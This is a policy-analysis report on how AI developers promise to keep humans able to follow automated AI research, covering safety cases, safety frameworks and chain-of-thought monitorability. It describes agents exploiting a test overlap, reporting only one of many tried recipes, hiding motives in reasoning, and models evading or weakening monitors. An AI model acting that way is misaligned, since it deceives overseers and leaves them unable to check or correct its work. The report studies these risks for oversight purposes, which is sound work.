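These percentages imply that for every 100 units of computing power that went to Astra before the restrictions, about 293 went to the other models. A week later, on the same scale, Astra received about 41 units and the others about 343, so the total fell by about 2%, from 393 to 384.

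The data cover one week and one kind of training, and OpenAI says only that they are consistent with researchers moving their work to other models. The move may also have been sensible, since running Astra less reduced the danger if Astra was the dangerous model. But research as a whole continued at nearly the same scale, judging by computing power.

A pause on Astra gives people little extra time to understand what agents have found, because agents can discover a better training recipe on an older model and researchers can apply it to Astra's successor. To give people that time, OpenAI would have to promise a company-wide limit, such as a cap on the total computing power for experiments or on the number of agent-made changes not yet explained. OpenAI concludes from its data that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how best to use computing power that falls under new controls.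 It could use some of that power to explain earlier results, but it doesn't promise to.

### Safety cases and the Model Spec

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators and engineers already rely on them in industries like aviation and nuclear power. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse rigorously. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. IT之家 reports that by 18 November OpenAI was describing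 safety cases as part of its process and accepting that the extra evidence would slow its releases.

Safety cases could improve human understanding of automated research more than anything in the Preparedness Framework. A safety case requires someone to explain why a training run is safe, and critics can then look for the weakest step in the argument. In the training recipe example, a good safety case might have to explain how moving the mathematical texts affects the finished model. But it would cover only the effect on safety, so the researchers could still be wrong about why the recipe saves computation.

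An agent could also write the safety case. If the people who approve it can't defend it without the agent's help, it hasn't improved the company's understanding. The unaided interview that Bodkin and colleagues propose would be a good way to check whether they can. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. That should test the safety argument, though it won't necessarily test how well OpenAI's staff understand it.

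OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how it wants its models to behave, much as Claude's constitution does for Anthropic. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know. A research agent that followed this would admit that it hadn't checked whether the texts it moved overlapped with the test. That would help the researcher a great deal, but it wouldn't be enough to make the work easy to follow. CNA's summary doesn't mention any counterpart to Anthropic's request for legible work. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new text.

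### What OpenAI asks of everyone

OpenAI describes the loss of understanding most plainly when it addresses governments and rivals. In its September proposals for international standards, it warned that people could lose practical control of AI development if they could not oversee research they no longer understood (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*, 2026). OpenAI proposed common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. The standards would be technical, and each government would decide whether to make them law. OpenAI did not want them to become a licensing or approval scheme.

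Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's view that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". In its frontier policy blueprint, OpenAI recommends that the law require companies to track their progress in public.

On 9 September, according to Arab48's *أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), OpenAI also called for clear criteria for when to slow or stop developing new models. OpenAI's own promise, made three days earlier, includes no such criteria.

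On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect a model's behaviour and aims by watching its reasoning and actions.

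This proposal is unusual because it would limit how intelligent AI can be so that people can still understand it. People might still lose track of AI research, because there can be too much of it to follow even when it isn't too difficult. An agent no smarter than its supervisor can try 40 training recipes overnight and report only one, and a company can run thousands of such agents. Limiting each model's intelligence would not prevent this.

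The proposal also lacks detail. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It has published its models' scores, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits either. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Altman and Brockman end by saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They call this a commitment, but it is closer to a preference, since they don't say what OpenAI would take as a sign that humanity was losing control.

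### What being part of the loop requires

Pachocki doesn't define what it would mean for people to be part of the loop, and his talk of "finding ways" suggests that OpenAI hasn't decided how to do it. The phrase could mean that people approve the work, direct it, or understand it. In the training recipe example, a researcher approves the change by reading that it saves 2% and letting it through. They direct the work if they chose to look for cheaper training and can tell the agent to try something else. They could do both without learning about the discarded variants or the possible overlap with the test.

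In OpenAI's account of its present practice, people mostly direct the work, by setting priorities, and approve it, by deciding whether to scale or deploy a system. They also judge which results to pursue. This comes closer to understanding, because judging a result well requires knowing how it might be wrong, though a person can also judge results by picking the highest score.

There is a reasonable case for letting people direct AI research without understanding it in detail. The head of a large laboratory sets its course without following every experiment, and the democratic control of AI that OpenAI says it wants can't depend on voters reading training code. But the head of a laboratory relies on staff who do follow the experiments and can object when one looks wrong. If agents run the experiments, analyse them and write the summaries, the head has only the agents' word for where the research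 stands, and so can still give orders but has little basis for deciding which ones to give.

Automated research is also likely to become harder to understand. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says results become harder to interpret as systems grow more capable. Approving results takes no more effort than before, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to count people as part of the loop even if they approve results without understanding them.

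The joint research that Weston and Foerster propose would keep people more fully in the loop, because people usually understand at least the parts of the work they have done themselves. Pachocki's aim allows for this kind of collaboration. But OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that works "under human supervision", and people could supervise it just by giving directions and approving results.

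## What have Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers committed to?

Google DeepMind has promised to produce a safety case before it uses a sufficiently capable model to automate its own research. Meta considers understanding its AI systems one of the main ways to keep control of them. Neither company promises that its staff will understand the research its AI systems do. Microsoft and xAI say less about the subject.

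All four companies have published safety frameworks, an idea METR introduced in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. These four companies tie their safeguards mainly to tests of the model. Human understanding is hard to fit into this design because it depends on people's abilities as well as the model's.

### Google DeepMind's research thresholds

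Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest version on the company's list in late July. It has two capability thresholds for machine-learning research, called acceleration and automation.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation threshold when it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at about the same cost. "Any team" probably means every team, which would put the threshold close to Anthropic's, where models could replace the whole research staff. If it means at least one team, Google DeepMind would reach the threshold much sooner.

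A model can cross the acceleration threshold only after people have used it for research and progress has sped up, so any safeguard triggered by the threshold starts late. Google DeepMind partly allows for this with slightly earlier warning points called alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the actual threshold and prepares a response. In its announcement of the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) also said that it applies safeguards before models reach its thresholds, as part of normal development.

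To judge whether it is near either threshold, the company may use information about its own research progress as well as tests of the model, because it thinks no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. This is sensible, since a speed-up should show in the company's own work first. But the company doesn't define "substantially", and data on the pace of research wouldn't show whether the researchers could explain their faster results.

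### A safety case before research use

Once a model has crossed either threshold, Google DeepMind allows "high-risk internal deployments" only after an internal governance body has found the remaining risk acceptable, partly on the basis of a safety case. Its glossary gives automating machine-learning research as an example of such a deployment, so the company requires a safety case before it uses such a model for automated research, even if the model is never released. OpenAI's nearest rule is weaker, since OpenAI says only that it may require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

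The two companies also apply safety cases at different points. In the training recipe example, Google DeepMind's safety case would cover the agent that proposes moving the mathematical texts, while the safety cases that OpenAI wants developers to write would cover the training run that uses the new recipe. An advantage of Google DeepMind's approach is that the safety case comes before the research starts, but one approval then covers everything the agent does afterward. The agent might propose hundreds of recipe changes under the same safety case without anyone having to explain any of them.

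The safety case would be based on factors such as how the model tends to behave and how effective the safeguards are given what it can do. A good safety case might show that the agent is very unlikely to sabotage an experiment or evade its monitors. Like OpenAI's reports on safeguards, it could do this without explaining why the agent's results hold.

Google DeepMind also doesn't say how much of the work a model must do before its use counts as automating research. Asking a model for a few lines of code presumably isn't a high-risk deployment, and having a thousand agents run experiments overnight presumably is, but most current practice lies somewhere between. The company exempts "further development" from the requirement, so it could keep training a model that it had not yet approved for use in research.

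Google DeepMind's assessments may also come too late. The company commits to a full capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. It also says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but this sets no deadline for a model that only its staff use. If researchers began using a new model in January and the company released it in April, the full assessment might not happen until just before the release. Until then, the company might not know that it needed a safety case. An alert from an earlier model could prevent this, but only if that model had come close enough to a threshold.

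Google DeepMind does not say which governance body would approve the safety case, and the framework doesn't require the company to publish it. If a model past a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the update an improvement overall, but called the governance section thin and noted that the company still relies on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

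### What its safeguards protect against

None of the safeguards that Google DeepMind lists for machine-learning research concerns human understanding. Its examples are limits on what a model can access, monitoring with a way to escalate problems, auditing, and training the model to behave as intended. Auditing could include checking whether researchers understand an agent's work, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, but the company doesn't say what its audits would examine. Because the list isn't exhaustive, the company could add such a check without changing the framework.

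It is more specific about security. It recommends that developers protect a model's weights from theft and tampering at level 3 of a scale from RAND, an American research institute, if the model is past the acceleration threshold, and at level 4 if it is past the automation threshold. These recommendations are for the whole field, and Google DeepMind may accept a lower level for itself if, for example, its security matches what others apply to similar models. One measure it mentions for a lower level is reviewing training data for signs of tampering. In the recipe example, this review might detect altered texts, but moving texts to the end of a run isn't tampering, and the review would not explain the saving.

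Another threshold may bring research agents under review earlier than the acceleration threshold, because it doesn't depend on a measured speed-up. It applies when Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control, given how well it notices its circumstances and evades basic oversight. The company then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal research use, and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, if the risk is unacceptable. These safeguards are meant for models that work against people, and don't address the risk that people no longer understand what a cooperative model is doing.

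In explaining why it recommends only level 3 for acceleration, Google DeepMind says it expects faster research to come from systems of models built into workflows, rather than from a model alone. Whether a researcher can follow automated research also depends on the whole system, including how many agents are running, what they record, who reads the records and how much time the reader has. But the company assesses risk one model at a time, and its required safety case concerns a model's abilities and behaviour. If a team doubled the number of agents each person supervises without changing the model, it isn't clear that the company would revisit the safety case.

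### Meta and the ability to evaluate

Meta connects automated research to human understanding more directly. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta announced the framework alongside a safety report on its Muse Spark model, and noted that the section on loss of control was new.

Meta focuses on two means of control that would have to fail before people lost control of an AI system: its ability to oversee systems while they operate and its ability to "understand system behavior and capabilities before deployment". Meta says automated research could prevent that understanding by accelerating AI development until new abilities and behaviours emerged faster than the company could evaluate them.

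Meta, however, uses "understanding" to mean evaluating the model that comes out of the research, which covers much less than understanding the research itself. If Meta trained a large model with the new recipe, its tests might accurately show how that model behaves, but they would not have to show why the recipe saves computation or how many variants the agent discarded. Such evaluation is still valuable, because a company that can't keep up with its models' behaviour is in more immediate danger than one that can't explain an efficiency gain.

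Meta tests for this danger in two stages. A model passes the first stage if it can consistently complete software tasks that would take an experienced professional two hours or more. This threshold is fairly low, given that OpenAI's agents already succeed at some tasks of four to eight hours, though often with human help. Meta then tests whether the model can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta, or whether AI progress has substantially accelerated.

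Unlike Google DeepMind, Meta defines substantial acceleration. Models would have to reach the top of new benchmarks (standard tests of ability) within six months of the benchmarks' release. They would have to do this in several fields, such as mathematical reasoning and multi-step computer tasks, on at least two recent benchmarks per field released within 18 months of each other. This definition is easier to check than an impression of rapid progress, but if a field's two benchmarks appeared a year apart, Meta might need 18 months from the first release to confirm the pattern. Easy benchmarks could also make ordinary progress look like acceleration.

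If a model could substantially contribute to one of these scenarios, Meta uses further analysis, including safety cases, to rate the model's risk as high or critical. Meta can deploy a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and it defines deployment to include use by its own staff. If the risk is critical, Meta will continue developing the model only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated the safeguards. This would limit the problem Meta describes, because development would have to wait for the evaluators.

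Meta's definition of critical risk includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". This applies only if the model would be an essential factor in a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned setting. Like OpenAI's rule on unexplained alerts, this part of the definition treats a lack of understanding as a reason to stop, but neither company extends the idea to ordinary research results.

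The framework also has a gap because its definition of frontier AI covers models that Meta is developing for deployment. If Meta's researchers relied on another company's coding agent, the framework's tests for autonomous research would not apply to it, although the researchers could lose track of the work as easily as they could with Meta's own models.

### The risk Meta cannot yet measure

Later in the framework, Meta describes a "loss of human oversight capacity", in which people "cannot effectively understand, review, or override AI decisions". Meta suggests this could happen if a company builds AI deeply into its operations, if AI produces more than people can supervise, or if people rely on AI to do the supervising for so long that they lose the skill themselves. It warns that this loss can be gradual, and that people may not discover they can no longer intervene effectively until a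 system malfunctions.

This resembles the problem of automated research. A researcher who reads every recipe change this year might read only the agent's summaries next year, and a year later might no longer be able to spot a suspicious result. Each step could seem reasonable at the time.

But Meta lists this loss as an "emerging" outcome, meaning one that it wants to investigate but has no threshold or safeguard for yet. It says that evaluation methods are too immature, and that it expects to need new kinds of tests and monitoring, including analysis of how its staff use models internally. That is a fair reason, since a threshold that nobody can measure would do little good. Still, the unaided interviews that Bodkin and colleagues propose would be a plausible starting point. Meta could ask researchers to explain a sample of AI-produced results each year and see whether their answers got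 worse.

Even with better tests, Meta's main framework might not cover this risk. It generally includes a catastrophic outcome only if the effects are immediate or impossible to remedy, and Meta says harms that unfold gradually may not qualify. A slow loss of understanding could therefore be excluded until it was too late to reverse. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other safety processes, which the framework doesn't describe.

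Meta makes a firmer promise about the models that the research produces. When it releases a frontier model, it will publish a preparedness report that discloses known problems with its safety testing, including training changes that make the model harder to interpret. For models it uses internally, Meta promises regular risk assessments but will give summaries to the relevant authorities only "as appropriate". Anthropic, by contrast, publishes its Risk Reports.

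### Co-improvement

In their December 2025 paper on co-improvement, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster argue for research in which people and AI improve each other's understanding. This approach would help prevent the loss of skill that Meta fears. Besides reporting the saving, an agent working this way on the training recipe might show the researcher which discarded variants cast doubt on the result, and the researcher might point out that the test contains an unusual number of mathematics questions. Both would then be better able to judge the next change.

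The paper is a recommendation by two Meta employees and doesn't commit the company. Meta's framework, published about four months later, doesn't mention co-improvement. Its research tests measure how much a model can do without people. It has no test of whether researchers understand more after working with the model, which a company that had adopted co-improvement as policy would also want to measure. This doesn't mean Meta rejected the idea, since a policy on catastrophic risk isn't the obvious place to set out how researchers should work. Some teams may already work this way, but people outside Meta can't hold the company to the proposal.

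### Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) includes automated research under "advanced autonomy", which it defines as a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks on its own, "including AI research and development". Microsoft rates the risk from low to critical and applies safeguards until the risk is low or medium. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment until its methods improve.

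Microsoft also checks its most advanced models for signs of dangerous abilities early, during the first stage of training. Itzchecks them again at later stages and before deployment, and then at least every six months. It could therefore identify a capable research model before staff begin to rely on it. The framework's examples of safety measures are less relevant. They are refusing harmful requests, giving guidance to those who deploy the model, monitoring for abuse and other problems, and releasing the model in phases. The guidance would describe the model's abilities and limitations, which could help a researcher know when to distrust an agent but would not explain what the agent had done in a particular experiment.

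Microsoft's rules for its own evaluations of what models can do come closer to what human understanding of research would require, though they don't cover research that models carry out. Evaluators must record their assumptions, method and results, say how robust the method is, and note any concerns about its validity. If Microsoft required the same for the recipe change, someone would have to write down any doubts about the test, which might reveal the overlap with the texts the agent had moved.

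xAI's framework, which took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026), does not mention automated AI research in its introduction or its sections on risk management and incident reporting. The closest passage is about loss of control. There, xAI says its practice centres on "scalable model oversight", training against behaviours such as deception, and testing agents in closed environments. Researchers generally use "scalable oversight" to mean ways of supervising AI on work that is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided. That could include helping people understand research, but xAI doesn't explain what its oversight involves.

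xAI calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It adds that many of them assume abilities such as hacking, which it tracks anyway as part of preventing misuse. This is a reasonable way to deal with a model that tries to escape. It doesn't help when people lose track of research by a well-behaved model. xAI does promise to continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it doesn't say that losing track of research would count as a risk.

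The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all received failing grades. The grades cover safety in general, so they are only indirect evidence about human understanding of automated AI research.

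The table sets out the statements in each framework that come nearest to human understanding of automated research.

| Developer | Document and date | Nearest statement | Grade | What it would help people understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Produce a safety case before using a model past a research threshold to automate AI research | Conditional duty | Decisions about whole models |
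| Meta | *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, 7 April 2026 | Complete risk assessments and validate safeguards before developing a critical-risk model further | Conditional duty | Decisions about whole models |
| Meta | Same | Disclose known training changes that make a released model harder to interpret | Conditional duty | Reasoning of the released model |
| Meta | Same | Investigate how people might lose the ability to understand, review or override AI decisions | Public goal | Reasoning and decisions, if it leads to a safeguard |
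| Microsoft | *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2026 | Pause development and deployment if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk, including one from autonomous AI research | Conditional duty | None directly |
| xAI | *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 30 June 2026 | Centre its work on loss of control on "scalable model oversight" and other measures | Description of present practice | Unclear, since xAI doesn't define the oversight |

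## Have developers promised to keep AI reasoning readable?

OpenAI has a rule against supervising the text its models write while they reason, and has said it won't let its ability to monitor the models decline beyond a limit. Anthropic appears to have a similar aim for training. Both companies, however, have accidentally let graders see the text. These are the most technical promises about human understanding, because they concern what a company rewards during training and take careful engineering to keep.

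### Why the reasoning text is informative

A company that trains a reasoning model with reinforcement learning can reward only the outcome, such as a correct answer or a working program, and leave the chain of thought unscored. In the training recipe example, the agent might write that it is moving the mathematical texts because the test contains so many mathematics questions. If only the outcome were scored, this remark wouldn't affect the agent's reward. But if a grader also penalized such remarks in the reasoning, the agent could earn more reward either by no longer exploiting the test or by no longer mentioning that it was doing so. In the second case, the researcher would get the same flawed recipe with an explanation that no longer revealed the flaw.

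*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, a model may tend to write out its reasoning even though it doesn't have to, and that tendency could change.

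There is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps detect misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model read another's reasoning on programming tasks and look for cases where the second model exploited a flaw in the task to gain reward. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the second model's actions and outputs, and it worked even when the monitor was the weaker model.

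Even if a company doesn't score a model's reasoning during training, the reasoning may be incomplete or unclear. The model can act on an aim without writing it down if the task doesn't require much reasoning. Its wording can also drift away from ordinary English, because training doesn't reward clarity. And if the company rewards final answers for looking good, the model may learn to make its reasoning look good too, because the same network writes both. A researcher who finds nothing suspicious in an agent's reasoning therefore has some evidence about its motives, but not proof.

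### The request of July 2025

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* is also the origin of the industry's shared request to protect this text. Its 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Pachocki was one of them. They asked frontier developers to do three things:

- develop standard tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning;
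- publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards once credible tests exist;
- weigh the results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

A developer might, for example, go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. It might also consider whether to use a new architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and explain its decision in the system card.

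The paper states that it represents the views of the individual authors and not necessarily those of their institutions, so it didn't bind their employers. Even a company that adopted every recommendation would only have to consider monitorability, and could still decide to give some of it up. Korbak and colleagues defend this flexibility because they think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising some of a model's reasoning could make the model much better aligned. A firm promise never to do so would rule this out.

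They also declined to recommend that companies show the reasoning to users. More readers might spot more problems, but companies would be under pressure to train their models to make the reasoning look safe if customers could read all of it.

### What the developers say they do

OpenAI had already acted on that concern. According to Pachocki, it hid the chain of thought in its first reasoning product, o1-preview, mainly to protect the text from such pressure, and partly to stop others from training their models on it. Withholding the text from the public is part of how OpenAI keeps it informative, but it also limits what outsiders can check. Pachocki says OpenAI has since "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process", which describes what OpenAI has tried to do but doesn't promise that the rule will last.

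OpenAI has done much of what the 2025 paper recommended on measurement. It has released data and code from its monitorability tests, added results to the system cards of several older models, and said it hopes other developers will report their own results.

Anthropic's position is less clear from its disclosures. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, attributes an early case of training on the reasoning, in Claude Opus 4, to unclear priorities about whether to avoid it. Anthropic reported later cases as accidents, which implies that by then it meant to keep the reasoning from affecting the reward. But an implied intention is weaker than a stated rule and doesn't tell the public when Anthropic would make an exception.

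Google DeepMind's framework lists chain-of-thought monitoring as a possible safeguard for a model that could undermine human control. Monitoring requires readable text, so the company has a reason to keep the text readable, but planning to monitor it doesn't commit the company to training models in a way that does so. Meta has promised to disclose known training changes that make a released model harder to interpret. This would help by informing the public of such changes, though it wouldn't prevent them.

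### Accidental grading

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their graders saw reasoning text during training. Redwood reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training.

Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8% of the episodes were faulty, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them only about once in 4,000 attempts. The same sample would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. For rarer faults, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning text and checks whether the reward changes.

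Redwood also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from these errors. Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its case that its models were safe, so protecting the text was not among its top priorities. The greater concern is that when agents do most of the development work, an agent that mainly tries to pass the checks it expects could easily miss similar errors, and a busy researcher might miss them too.

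OpenAI found its own errors with a new automated system that searched past training runs. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes in question. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small, because the grader's access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores and the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant.

In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed, and said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models. But the evidence could have missed a rare effect. If a model mentioned a troubling aim in one of every thousand affected episodes, and the grader penalised only those, the model might learn not to mention it while its average monitorability stayed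 the same. The reviewer knew of nothing public that ruled this out, and noted that the reassurance depended partly on trusting OpenAI. Before these errors came to light, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning text out of training.

### What happened with Astra

OpenAI's earlier research had been encouraging. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much. Another post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, treated the models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring.

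Astra reversed both findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in the model's chain-of-thought monitorability. The main tests use a second model as a monitor, which has to work out something specific about how Astra handled a task. For instance, testers might give Astra a hint, and the monitor judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero.

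For most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that also saw the model's actions generally did worse on Astra too, while one that saw only actions did better. OpenAI mainly attributes the lower scores to shorter and less informative reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. It remained in a few tests because Astra gave a reason that seemed unrelated to what had changed its answer. In research, this could look like the agent that justifies its recipe as better for learning when it had actually noticed the test's mathematics questions.

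The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured some of the underlying abilities. Its results appear in the same system card.

| What the institute measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the mathematics problems the model solves half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Share of samples in which the model followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% |

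The first result means Astra can do much more without writing anything a person could read. That result may be somewhat inflated, since some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. The second result matters because a model with more control over its reasoning text could shape what a reader learns from it. The institute could generally still understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. It didn't test whether Astra avoids monitors in practice, and made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall.

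OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respects safety and security limits better than Sol did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is relevant evidence, but if the flags came from a monitor that reads reasoning, less informative reasoning could also have lowered the count.

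In the essay where he sets out the aim of keeping people in the loop, Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary around the text it tries to leave alone.
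- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and influencing it.
- Improvements in the first stage of training have made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

The first reason is especially relevant to automated research. An agent that runs experiments overnight writes notes, instructions and reports for other agents, and a company has good reason to reward clear and accurate ones. This makes it hard to tell which parts of the record are private reasoning that should not be graded.

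### Promises about method and promises about outcome

OpenAI says it largely kept its rule while training Astra. It is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, yet monitorability still fell. A developer can therefore keep a promise about its training method while losing the understanding that the method was supposed to protect. Redwood had warned of this in its review of the earlier errors, arguing that outsiders shouldn't focus too heavily on whether companies train on the reasoning, because other causes could matter more, such as training new models on the output of older ones.

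Promises about method still have advantages, because a company controls what its graders see and its engineers can check this. But it may not know how to guarantee readable reasoning, and OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has so much control over its text. A promise to maintain a particular monitorability score could also backfire if the company trained its models to score well on the test.

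The table separates the main statements by what they cover.

| Who made the statement | Statement | Grade | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It tries not to supervise the reasoning process | Description of present practice | Method |
| OpenAI | Preserving chain-of-thought monitorability is a "core goal" of its research | Public goal | Outcome |
| OpenAI | It will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations | Conditional duty, in loose terms | Outcome |
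| Anthropic | Graders saw reasoning text by accident | Description of practice, with an implied aim | Method |
| Google DeepMind | It may monitor reasoning if a model could undermine human control | Conditional duty, with monitoring as one option | Use of the text |
| Meta | It will disclose known training changes that make a released model harder to interpret | Conditional duty | Disclosure |
| Korbak and colleagues | Developers should measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them | Recommendation to the industry | Outcome and disclosure |

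OpenAI's promise about a limit is the most important of these because it addresses the outcome directly, but OpenAI doesn't say where the limit is. The word "further" also means that the promise starts from Astra's reduced level, so OpenAI has accepted the loss so far.

In its December research, OpenAI described a "monitorability tax", the extra computing cost of using a smaller model that reasons for longer to get similar ability and more informative text. A developer could make a more specific promise to accept this cost for agents that do AI research, where a hidden reason for one change might affect the next model. This would be expensive, and competitors might not do the same.

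Competition could also weaken any single company's promise. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which reuse some of their layers and so can do more reasoning before writing anything. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

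### What could replace readable reasoning

OpenAI argues that monitoring doesn't have to depend on the chain of thought. It is exploring activation monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in the numbers inside a network as it runs, and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. Activation monitoring could detect reasoning that a model never writes down. Pachocki hopes to combine such methods with reading the chain of thought, and he thinks researchers may find ways to make the chain of thought more informative again. OpenAI acknowledges real uncertainty about whether these efforts will be enough.

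Even if they work, they might give people less understanding than readable text does. An activation monitor could indicate that an agent was probably being deceptive when it proposed the recipe change. That would be a good reason to stop the change, but the researcher still wouldn't have an account of the agent's thinking that they could question or explain to a colleague.

The same problem could arise with text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). It also suggests studying whether AI monitors could understand reasoning that people can't. If they could, a company might truthfully report that its models were still monitorable even if none of its researchers could read their reasoning.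 So a promise to preserve human understanding would have to specify that people can follow the text.

### Why the result works

Readable reasoning mainly shows why an agent acted. Even if the agent's chain of thought were complete and honest and included all 40 trials, the researcher wouldn't know whether the saving came from better learning or from the overlap with the test. The agent might not know either, because it can find a better recipe by trial and error without understanding why it is better.

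Reading an AI's reasoning can still help with this. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers have used such reasoning to find flaws in tests, including cases where models may have memorised answers. In the recipe example, reading the reasoning would help only if the agent had noticed the overlap and written it down.

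## What do the developers' own reports show about human understanding?

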